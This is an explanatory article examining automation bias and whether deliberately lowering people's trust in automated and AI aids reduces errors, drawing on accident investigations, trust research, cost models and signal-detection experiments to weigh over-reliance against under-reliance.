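# Deliberately lowered trust as a remedy for automation bias: evidence and limits

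## What are automation bias and undertrust?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, even evidence that contradicts it. Researchers first studied it among pilots and people who monitor machinery, and more recently among users of artificial intelligence. One proposed remedy is to make people trust such systems less, so that they check them more. This treats undertrust, meaning trust below what a system's reliability warrants, as an aim of training or design rather than a fault in the user. But people who trust a system less may also ignore it when it is right.

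The review *Trust in automation* (2004), by Lee and See, opens with an example of each failure. A cruise ship's crew followed a faulty navigation system onto a shoal, and paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

In June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), about 52 minutes after departure the GPS receiver's antenna cable had separated enough that the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed alone. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours and grounded about 17 miles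 from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB put damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The officers had other evidence available. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, and the NTSB concluded that the autopilot could have detected a large discrepancy near the shoals if it had been able to compare the GPS and Loran-C positions. The officers plotted their hourly fixes from the GPS alone. Early in the evening the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for the buoy, although glare off the water kept him from seeing it by eye. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red ones, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, in the trade magazine Professional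 Mariner, describes a last report of "blue and white water dead ahead", which he also acknowledged without acting.

Lee and See take the paper-mill case from Shoshana Zuboff's field studies, published in 1988, of operators adapting to computerised manufacturing. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefit. Zuboff also found more trust and acceptance among operators with earlier exposure to computers, which suggests that refusal can depend as much on the operator's history as on the machine's performance. Accident records are likely to undercount this sort of failure, because no public inquiry follows when a working controller stays switched off.

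### Errors, misuse and disuse

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they followed a track based on bad position data. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The officers also missed the ship's drift because the autopilot raised no alarm about the lost signal.

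Writers define "omission" differently. Some use it for missing a problem that the system failed to flag. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) uses it for failing to act on an accurate signal, which is nearly the opposite situation because the system was right. The difference matters for attempts to lower trust, since a warier operator should catch more unflagged problems but may well ignore more correct alarms. A single count of "omissions" that combined the two would hide this trade-off.

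In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, terms that cover both too much reliance and too little. Use is the neutral term for an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, including automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not.

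According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse. When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound cases, and one case in a thousand is faulty. Over a million cases, it will flag 990 real faults and 9,990 sound cases, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An operator who ignores these alarms has correctly learned that most of them are false. Designers produce this result when they set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is.

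The NTSB's finding on the Royal Majesty includes both misuse and abuse. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as a probable cause, along with the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the bridge system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. More suspicious officers might well have saved the ship, but the autopilot would still have been unable to detect the loss of its own position signal.

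### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Following a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they describe a sequence in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change reliance even when trust stays the same.

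Not everyone who errs has the wrong degree of trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes operators who misjudge the value of the automated or manual method from operators who never recognise that both are available. Better information about reliability can correct a misjudgement, but it is less clear what it would do for someone who never noticed the choice.

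Some measurements support the distinction between trusting automation and failing to check it. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave participants a questionnaire on "complacency potential", made up largely of questions about trust in various machines. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%. If trust simply made people stop checking, high scorers would have detected fewer failures than low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, and say that the idea needs investigation.

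Merritt and colleagues gave a newer questionnaire they had built to 475 online respondents and asked how often they would monitor automated systems in imagined busy situations. Attitudes toward monitoring predicted the answers (a correlation of −0.42 with complacency) and added predictive power beyond every other trait in the study, including a general propensity to trust machines. Because respondents described imagined behaviour, the result is only suggestive about what people do at a real console.

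How much trust is appropriate depends on the system. Lee and See use a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust, which matches capability, is the diagonal. Overtrust is above the diagonal, and undertrust, which they call "distrust", is below it.

They add two properties of trust that matter as much as its level. Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones; a person who trusts a 60% accurate aid and a 95% accurate aid almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular function and moment. The fault detector described above deserves little trust when it sounds an alarm but a great deal when it is silent, because it misses only ten faults in a million cases. The Royal Majesty's GPS, accurate to within 100 metres when fully working, deserved its officers'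 trust for 52 minutes. Then the cable came apart, and the same level of trust became overtrust.

Lowering trust uniformly moves a person down the graph. This doesn't by itself improve resolution or specificity, so it doesn't help the person tell wrong outputs from right ones. Any benefit has to come from the extra checking that lower trust prompts.

### How much checking is enough

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes justify, but people often use the word more loosely. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety investigations, relays the complaint that a standard scheme for classifying human factors in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it. Researchers have often inferred complacency from the outcome, reasoning that an operator who missed a failure was complacent. Merritt and colleagues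 point out that this is somewhat circular, since it defines complacency partly by the result that complacency should explain.

The psychologist Neville Moray proposed judging operators against a best rate of checking. He called them complacent if they check less often than that, sceptical if they check more often, and "eutactic", from the Greek for well ordered, if they check at the best rate.

A simple cost model, made up here of round numbers, shows what a best rate involves. Let each check cost *c*. Let failures arrive at a rate of *λ* per hour and last until the next check, and let an undetected failure do harm *h* per hour. An operator who checks every *T* hours pays *c/T* per hour for checking. A failure runs for *T*/2 hours on average before a check catches it, so the expected harm is *λhT*/2 per hour. The sum of the two is smallest when

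*T* = √(2*c*/*λh*).

Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort, failures come once in 1,000 hours, and an undetected failure does 20 units of harm an hour. Checking every ten hours minimises the combined effort and harm, at 0.2 units an hour. The total rises to 0.52 for both a complacent operator who checks every 50 hours and a sceptical one who checks every two.

The eutactic operator in this example still leaves a failure running for five hours on average, and for nearly ten at worst. An investigator who looked in at hour nine would find a missed failure even though the operator had done nothing wrong. Evidence of complacency therefore has to come from how the operator checks. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed failures looked less at the display for the automated process. This is better evidence than the miss alone, but it doesn't establish how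 often they should have looked.

That norm is hard to set. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In the ten-hour example, by contrast, a system that failed a hundred times less often would need only a tenth of the checks. The validity of a charge of complacency therefore depends on the penalties chosen for the norm.

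In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, the automation's reliability affected complacency when participants had several tasks but not when they had one. Shifting attention to the manual work may be rational if the automation rarely fails. It can also happen when trust is low, because a busy person may neglect a system they have a low opinion of.

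### Correcting trust, lowering it, or adding checks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnostics, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The link with attitudes gives some reason to try adjusting people's trust, but the effect of effort could remain even in someone whose trust exactly matched the system's accuracy.

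Discussions of "lowering trust" often confuse three policies. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, but its users believe it is right 98% of the time. Telling them the true figure corrects overtrust by lowering their belief to the accurate level. Persuading them that the aid is right only 75% of the time, so that they check it more than its record warrants, is cultivated undertrust, which means deliberately holding users' trust below the system's true reliability. An employer could instead leave their beliefs alone and require everyone to write down an answer before seeing the aid's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice, and it can increase checking without changing trust.

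The cost model gives a rough estimate of the cost of undertrust. An operator who believes that failures are ten times as frequent as they are would check about every three hours instead of every ten, raising the cost from 0.2 to 0.35 units an hour. This estimate holds when the operator's judgement is otherwise sound, but the arguments for deliberately lowering trust assume that it isn't.

"Cultivated undertrust" describes a policy but is not an established term, so the relevant experiments go by other names. We can tell which policy an experiment tested only if we know where trust ended up relative to the system's true reliability. To judge whether the policy worked, we need the rates of both over-reliance, which is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its advice when it is right. Even a seemingly small rise in under-reliance can determine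 whether the policy helps. Suppose a warning about the 90% accurate aid leads people to reject an extra 30% of its wrong answers and an extra 5% of its right ones. In a hundred cases, they reject three more wrong answers and four or five more right ones. Whether this helps depends on how well they do unaided and how serious each kind of error is.

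## Why might too little trust be safer than accurate trust?

Too little trust might be safer than accurate trust because accepting a wrong output can do much more harm than rejecting a right one. People who accurately trust a very reliable system may also stop looking for its failures. Knowing how often a system fails helps a person decide when to rely on it, but for many systems nobody knows the true reliability, or the owner's interests differ from the user's.

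### Unequal harms

During the Iraq War in 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) lists these incidents among the harms of automation bias. If a crew has time to check again, doubting a correct warning may only delay their response briefly, whereas firing on a false one can kill people.

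A difference like this is a reason to rely on the system less. It doesn't follow that the crew should believe the system is worse than it is. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on research into human-computer interaction, sets out a decision rule that keeps the two apart. Let *m* be the user's estimate of the probability that the machine is right, and *p* the same estimate for the user's own answer. A right decision earns a reward *R* and a wrong one costs a loss *L*. Then:

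value of relying = *mR* − (1 − *m*)*L*

value of not relying = *pR* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The user should rely on the machine when the first value is larger. Subtracting the second from the first gives (*m* − *p*)(*R* + *L*), so the stakes don't affect which is larger, and the user should rely on the machine whenever it is more likely than the user to be right. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to reject advice, but they matter when the machine's errors do more harm than the user's own, for instance because the machine recommends firing and the user is inclined to wait.

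Suppose an aid is wrong 10% of the time, its user is wrong 20% of the time, and the aid's errors do three times as much harm. Counting only harm from errors, the expected harm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 if the user relies on the aid and 0.2 if not, so the user should reject the advice even while correctly believing that the aid is more accurate. A user who ignored the difference in harm but wrongly believed that the aid failed 30% of the time would make the same decision. Deliberately lowered trust can therefore substitute for weighing the harms, which may help people who won't weigh them under pressure. But the same false belief will lead them to reject advice they should take when the aid's errors are no more harmful than their own.

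### Rare failures

Someone whose trust in a very reliable system is accurate will rarely check it. In the cost model for checking, failures that are a hundred times rarer justify a tenth of the checks, so a failure that would have run for five hours on average now runs for fifty. The overall result is still better if harm builds up at a steady rate, because the total time in undetected failure falls by nine-tenths.

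Harm often speeds up, however. The Royal Majesty drifted for more than thirty hours before it hit anything. Suppose that a failure lasting *t* hours does harm *gt*², so that doubling the time quadruples the damage. With a check costing *c* every *T* hours and failures arriving at rate *λ*, the expected harm becomes *λgT*²/3 an hour, and the total cost is smallest when

*T* = (3*c*/2*λg*)^(1/3).

If failures become a hundred times rarer, the interval between checks should now be only about 4.6 times longer. An operator who knew the exact failure rate but assumed that harm was steady would make the interval ten times longer, and so check less than half as often as they should. Overestimating the failure rate would bring the operator closer to the right interval, but so would understanding the harm better.

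Experience can also mislead users. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, about 82% of people who have used it 200 times have never seen it fail. A clean record of 200 uses is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, but a user may well conclude that the system doesn't fail. Such users trust the system too much, and telling them the true rate would correct that. The argument for trust lower than the true rate warrants has to be that people who know the rate still lose the habit of checking the system's output.

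Some psychological research fits that argument. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which people in a distrustful state outperformed trusting people in unusual environments, where routine strategies work less well. A rare system failure creates that kind of environment. But the advantage did not hold in general, and operators spend nearly all their time with a system that is working normally. The review also cites the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls the distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people more sensitive to false information but also pushes them to disbelieve correct information.

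### Unknown reliability and conflicting interests

Users can't match their trust to a system's reliability if nobody has measured it. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people use large language models far beyond the purposes for which developers trained them, so the usual ways of establishing reliability don't work. A user who starts with little trust in such a system may unknowingly trust it much less than its reliability warrants. Starting with low trust seems defensible when early mistakes would be serious, provided that the user keeps comparing the system's answers with what turns out to be true. A user who declines the advice without checking it never learns that it was right, and so has no reason to become less cautious.

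Low trust can also be warranted when the company using a system and the people it affects have conflicting interests. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system to score people's risk of future illness and then raises their premiums. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, an applicant has good reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes money by overestimating risks. An accurate score may not serve the applicant's goals either, if it means they pay more. Low trust is therefore calibrated in this case, though it would look like undertrust if judged by the system's accuracy alone.

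The applicant also has no advice to accept or reject. Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take through their own decisions, and dangers, which come from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the score, and the applicant faces a danger. Distrust may lead the applicant to contest the decision or oppose the use of such scores, but these political and legal remedies have little bearing on how an operator should treat a fallible aid.

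### Distrust with good reasons

Writers who defend distrust of AI mostly mean distrust that has good reasons behind it. Paaßen and colleagues describe "healthy distrust" as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, toward a particular use of AI in its social setting. It has to rest on something else that the person trusts. A doctor can have a healthy distrust of an AI diagnosis because they trust their own experience with the disease. Many people have nothing similar to rely on when they encounter AI systems. Paaßen and colleagues suggest that distrust may be necessary for human oversight, since overseers who don't expect failures won't intervene.

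They concede that healthy distrust may keep people from using AI systems that would help them, and they defend this delay in adoption by pointing to past discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Because they count hesitancy that comes before reasoning as part of healthy distrust, they come close to accepting some undertrust as a tradeoff. Their case still depends on people having grounds for distrust, which differs from keeping trust below the level a system is known to deserve.

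Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that distrust is a separate attitude that can exist alongside trust. Following work on organisations by Roy Lewicki and colleagues, they associate trust with hope and assurance, and distrust with scepticism and vigilance. On this view, low trust and high distrust are different states. Someone high in both trust and distrust pursues the opportunities a partner offers while continually monitoring the risks. Such a person could use an AI system eagerly and still double-check its output.

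Peters and Visser reject simply lowering trust. They grant that it would make over-reliance less likely, but only because users would rely on the system less overall, and users need to withhold reliance only when the system is wrong. They recommend that users trust the system enough to use it, but distrust particular outputs when that is warranted. Lee and See would describe this as better specificity.

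The evidence that trust and distrust are separate is suggestive. Peters and Visser cite an analysis of the most common questionnaire on trust in automation, in which five of the twelve items measure distrust. The analysis supported treating trust and distrust as related but distinct. However, people sometimes answer negatively worded items differently whatever the subject, and this alone can make one attitude look like two. Peters and Visser also relay the complaint that research treating trust and distrust as separate has mostly repeated common-sense assumptions instead of testing them.

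A later experiment gives less support to the idea that distrust makes people more discerning. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images alone and then with mock AI advice, and asked them separately about trust and distrust. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (−0.39). People who reported more distrust lost less from incorrect advice (0.32) but also gained less from correct advice (−0.26). If distrust made people more discerning, it should have reduced the losses without reducing the gains. An instruction to stay sceptical reduced over-reliance only slightly, if at all, and increased under-reliance.

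Ratings and decisions may not show how vigilant a person is. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes measuring visual attention as well, since a person may inspect an output closely and then accept it. This would at least distinguish sceptics who check outputs from those who reject them without checking.

Suspicion is a narrower idea, which Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield define in *The construct of suspicion* (2014) as uncertainty, increased mental processing and a perception of possible ill intent, all occurring at once. The extra processing includes thinking of other explanations for a discrepancy, which the officers of the Royal Majesty failed to do when they saw unexpected lights. Bobko and colleagues conclude from their review that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it. If so, lowering trust might prompt the right kind of thinking, but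 they offer their model for further research and do not recommend undertrust. Their definition also fits a forged message better than a broken antenna cable, because it includes ill intent.

### What EU law asks of overseers

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the systems can and cannot do, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

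An overseer with accurate trust could meet all these demands. But the article mentions over-reliance and not under-reliance, so a developer who wanted to be seen to comply might prefer a strong warning to an accurate one.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation.

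Jovchevski and colleagues give a moral reason for oversight that doesn't depend on a system's accuracy. They argue that when a decision gravely affects someone, the human in charge owes that person reasons specific to their case. "The system is usually right" isn't enough if the overseer had evidence that it was wrong this time. This argument supports deliberating before acting, which an overseer can do while trusting the system exactly as much as it deserves. They call their goal "critical trust". They want to remove excessive trust, for example with prompts that make users reflect, but they also treat excessive scepticism as miscalibration.

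### Does trust cause automation bias?

Lowering trust can reduce automation bias only to the extent that people follow the machine because they trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two rival accounts. On the overtrust account, which they draw from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, people follow a system because they overestimate what it can do. On the cognitive-heuristic account, which comes from research by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, people use the system's output as a shortcut to avoid the effort of looking for information. They can do this without thinking highly of the machine.

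In Skitka's earlier experiments, people's belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow a recommendation that contradicted the available information. In a study published in 2000, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Skitka and colleagues argued that the contradicting information was easy to reach in the earlier work, and that attention and effort matter far more than belief when information is harder to get. If this is right, lowering trust should help most when the contrary evidence is already in front of the user and least when the user has to find it. That would be a serious weakness, because the main purpose of lowering trust is to make people look for such evidence.

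Jovchevski and colleagues build on the two accounts by separating weak automation bias, in which a person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which a person considers it and follows the system anyway. They illustrate the weak form with an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no decision support. One reason given for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information that could have verified the advice.

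The evidence cited for the strong form is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, first alone and then with AI assistance. They switched from their own assessment to the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates. The switch improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one 38 times, so refusing every switch would have prevented more errors than improvements. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

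One objection is that an expert who is unsure of their own estimate may be rational to defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is calibrated depends on the system's actual performance, as seen in the outcomes, and not on how confident the user feels. This reply is only partly convincing, because a doctor who trusts a 95% accurate aid exactly as much as it deserves will still accept some of its errors. The 38 harmful switches therefore don't by themselves prove overtrust.

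The better evidence comes from an experiment with a cooperation game, in which participants first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The label contained no information about the partner, so the difference probably came from what participants believed about AI. A correction to trust could reduce this kind of reliance.

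People also rely on systems they don't trust. According to the investigations that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, the Patriot operators followed the system's classifications even though they had seen that it was unreliable and that some displays were wrong. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not consider tools for predicting reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use them because following the tool reduced their personal and professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such institutional pressure as automation bias. The distinction matters less for preventing bad decisions, because lowering trust further wouldn't change these judges' reasons for using the tool.

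### When does rejecting more advice pay?

A study of doctors provides enough data to estimate roughly when lower trust would do more good than harm. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes this preliminary study before testing ways to adapt an AI's behaviour to its users' trust. Twenty doctors each worked through 30 invented patient cases with four possible diagnoses. For each case, they chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's choice and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was correct in 71% of cases and the doctors alone in 74%.

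The researchers looked at cases where the doctor's first choice differed from the AI's. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, against 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. If a single fall in trust produced both changes, doctors would accept 18 fewer of every 100 wrong diagnoses and reject 28 more of every 100 correct ones.

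Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and let *k* be the harm of an accepted error divided by the harm of a rejected correct answer. Lower trust pays when

18(1 − *q*)*k* > 28*q*.

If the two errors are equally harmful, *k* is 1 and lower trust pays only when *q* is below 18/46, or about 0.39.

The accuracies of the doctor and the AI determine *q*, if their errors are independent and each spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. With doctors at 74% and the AI at 71%, the possible disagreements are:

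- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.71 × 0.26 = 18.5% of all cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.29 × 0.74 = 21.5%.
- Both are wrong, with different answers, in 0.29 × 0.26 × ⅔ = 5.0%.

The AI is therefore right in 18.5 of every 45 disagreements, which makes *q* about 0.41 and the break-even *k* about 1.1. In 100 disagreements, lower trust would prevent about 10.6 accepted errors and add about 11.5 rejected correct answers. These numbers are close, so lower trust would be the better choice if an accepted error did slightly more harm than a rejected correct answer.

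The formula counts every rejected error as a full gain, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one. When the AI is wrong and the doctor disagrees, the doctor is also wrong about 19% of the time. Counting a gain only when the doctor is right raises the break-even *k*, as the last column shows.

| AI accuracy | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right (*q*) | Break-even *k* | Break-even *k*, counting only gains where the doctor was right |
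|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.41 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 85% | 0.62 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 44 | 54 |

The table assumes that the doctors would react to lower trust the same way at every level of AI accuracy, which nobody has tested here. It still complicates the argument from rare failures, because as a system improves, people may become worse at catching its errors, but a larger share of the advice they reject out of distrust is also correct. With an AI that is 95% accurate, an accepted error would have to do more than eight times as much harm as a rejected correct answer for lower trust to be safer.

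A ratio like that is hard to justify in diagnosis. The patient ends up with a wrong diagnosis whether the doctor accepts a wrong one from the AI or rejects a right one, so *k* should be near 1 unless the AI's mistakes are worse than the doctor's. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling such an AI might worry more about over-reliance because it could be held liable. The company's *k* may then be much higher than the patient's. A missile crew with time to check could have better reasons for a high *k*.

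The decision rule also changes how to interpret the near-even result at 71% AI accuracy. When these doctors and this AI disagree, the doctor is right 48% of the time, the AI 41%, and neither 11%. Accurate trust is therefore enough to lead a doctor who knows only the two accuracies, and considers the harms equal, to keep their own answer. At 95%, the AI is right in 84% of disagreements and the doctor in 13%, so a doctor with accurate trust should switch to the AI's answer, and any argument for undertrust would have to justify not switching.

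These calculations rest on weak causal evidence because Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign levels of trust at random. The doctors saw the correct answer after every case, so low trust may have followed a run of AI errors. Doctors who trusted the AI more may also have differed in skill. The sample is also small. At these accuracies, twenty doctors would produce only about 260 disagreements preceded by a trust rating, which the researchers then divided by trust level and by whether the AI was right. The ratings also cannot show whether low trust was undertrust, because a trust score of 4 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

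The two contrasts also cover different ranges of trust, with the rise in accepted errors at the top of the scale and the rise in rejected correct answers at the bottom. Lowering a doctor's trust from very high to middling might therefore prevent many of the accepted errors while causing fewer rejections of correct answers. But across the doctors and two groups of laypeople answering science questions, trust correlated more strongly with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90) than with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78). People may therefore start rejecting more good advice well before their trust gets very low.

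Checking also takes time, which the study's measures of reliance leave out. Let *s* be the harm from the extra checking time per disagreement, as a fraction of the harm from rejecting one correct answer. The condition becomes 0.18(1 − *q*)*k* > 0.28*q* + *s*. If *s* is 0.02, so that the extra checking in fifty disagreements does as much harm as rejecting one correct answer, the break-even *k* rises from 1.1 to 1.3 for the 71% accurate AI and from 8.4 to 9.1 for the 95% accurate one. A distrustful doctor may also recheck cases where the AI agrees with them. With the more accurate AI, these agreements make up about 70% of all cases, and the shared answer is right in nearly all of them.

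## Do people start out trusting automation too much or too little?

Lowering trust helps people who start out trusting a system too much and harms people who start out trusting it too little. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time and a warning lowers everyone's estimate of its accuracy by ten percentage points. Users who thought it was right 98% of the time end up close to the truth, while users who thought 75% end up further from it. Experiments have found both too much and too little initial trust. The result depends a good deal on how accurate the aid was and on whether the researchers counted cases where people rejected good advice as well as cases where they accepted bad advice.

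### How well could people use an aid?

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from background noise, sets a limit on how well a person and an aid can perform together. The ability to tell two states apart, such as a scan with a tumour and a scan without one, is measured by d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average evidence in the two states divided by the spread of the evidence within each. Someone with a d′ of zero is guessing. Someone who favours neither answer is right 77% of the time with a d′ of 1.5 and 84% with a d′ of 2.

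If the person and the aid make independent errors, the best they can do together is

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(aid)²).

A person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2 could together reach up to 2.5, or 89% correct, better than either alone. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) credits this limit to Pollack and Madans. They can reach it only if both report how strong their evidence is, not just a yes or no, and the final decision weighs the two correctly. When they tend to make the same mistakes, as a radiologist and an AI might when reading the same blurred image, the second opinion usually adds less.

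In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how close people come to the limit. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, sometimes alone and sometimes with a simulated aid. They were told, truthfully, that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether they had answered correctly. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54 on average, but they remained 1.00 below the limit. They would have scored 0.29 higher by leaving every decision to the better partner, which was usually the aid. These gaps imply a d′ of about 2.15 alone, 2.7 with the aid and 3.7 at the limit.

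Part of the shortfall is unsurprising, since the right weights are hard to compute. But in two of the experiments the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, and participants did no better than those who saw only "blue" or "orange". Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

Bartlett and McCarley think the most likely explanation is that participants adjusted their judgments toward the aid's advice, but too little. When the advice was "orange", they needed less orange in the image before they agreed, but they lowered this threshold by only about half as much as they should have. The table shows the calculated effect for a single user with the participants' average d′ and an aid that is right in 93 of 100 cases.

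| How the user treats the aid | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Errors in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 14% | 14% | 14.1 |
| Shifts the threshold as far as participants did | 31% | 5% | 6.8 |
| Shifts it by the ideal amount | 55% | 1% | 4.9 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 7.0 |

The ideal user accepts more than half of the aid's wrong answers, because catching more of them would mean rejecting too many right ones. Someone who always follows this aid would benefit from trusting it less, but only down to the ideal user's level. A warning that led someone in the second row to ignore the aid would more than halve their over-reliance but double their total errors. That warning would look successful in an experiment that measured only how often people accepted wrong advice.

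These figures describe one average user. The real participants made about ten errors in a hundred, probably because they differed in skill and in how far they shifted. The data fit another account about equally well, in which people who disagreed with the aid deferred to it at random, some almost never and others almost always. Lower trust would still do harm on that account, because people would defer less often to an aid that is usually more accurate than they are.

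A reluctance to follow advice that is nearly right for a poor aid can be serious undertrust of an accurate one. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, repeated the comparison with aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgements and the 60% aid did not, yet people's use of the aid was closest to the best possible at 60% and fell far short of it at 96%. By the formula, someone with a d′ of 2 could reach only 2.06 with the 60% aid but about 4.0 with the 96% aid, so neglecting the 60% aid would barely lower their performance.

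Studies of other tasks have also found that people use automated aids inefficiently. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding in simulated security screening. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people used a facial recognition system to help them judge whether two faces matched. They consistently did worse than the system alone. This shortfall is harder to dismiss than one measured against the theoretical limit, because the comparison doesn't assume that the person and the system make independent errors.

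### Signs of too much trust

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, is one of the larger tests of over-reliance, an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants. Online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Each participant checked ten tables, and the last seven counted toward the results.

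Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work led people to accept more wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues present as a cognitive shortcut, but also to reject fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a fuller statistical model showed no difference. Since accuracy didn't fall, the higher acceptance is weak evidence that people trusted the AI too much.

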